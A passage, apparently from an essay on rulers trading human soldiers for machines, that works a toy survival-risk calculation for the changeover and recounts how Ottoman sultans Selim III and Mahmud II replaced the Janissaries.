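If the toy model's 0.44 and 0.60 are the ruler's chances of surviving the next ten years without and with the changeover, an added risk of 27 per cent during the changeover cancels the benefit. Over twenty years the chances fall to 0.19 and 0.36, and the added risk that cancels the benefit rises to about 46 per cent. A young ruler, or one who wants to hand power to his son, therefore has more reason to attempt the changeover than an old one.

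The Ottoman sultans tried to build an obedient army with soldiers instead of machines. The Janissaries, an infantry corps that had become a political power in the capital, had deposed several sultans. In the 1790s Selim III began to raise a separate army on European lines, but in 1807 a revolt that the Janissaries supported forced him to disband it and removed him from the throne. Mahmud II, who became sultan the next year, waited until 1826 to act. By then he had put loyal men in key posts, secured the artillery and won over the leading religious scholars. When the Janissaries rebelled against his plans for a new force, his gunners shelled their barracks and he abolished the corps. Russia attacked two years later, while the new army was still half trained, and won the war.
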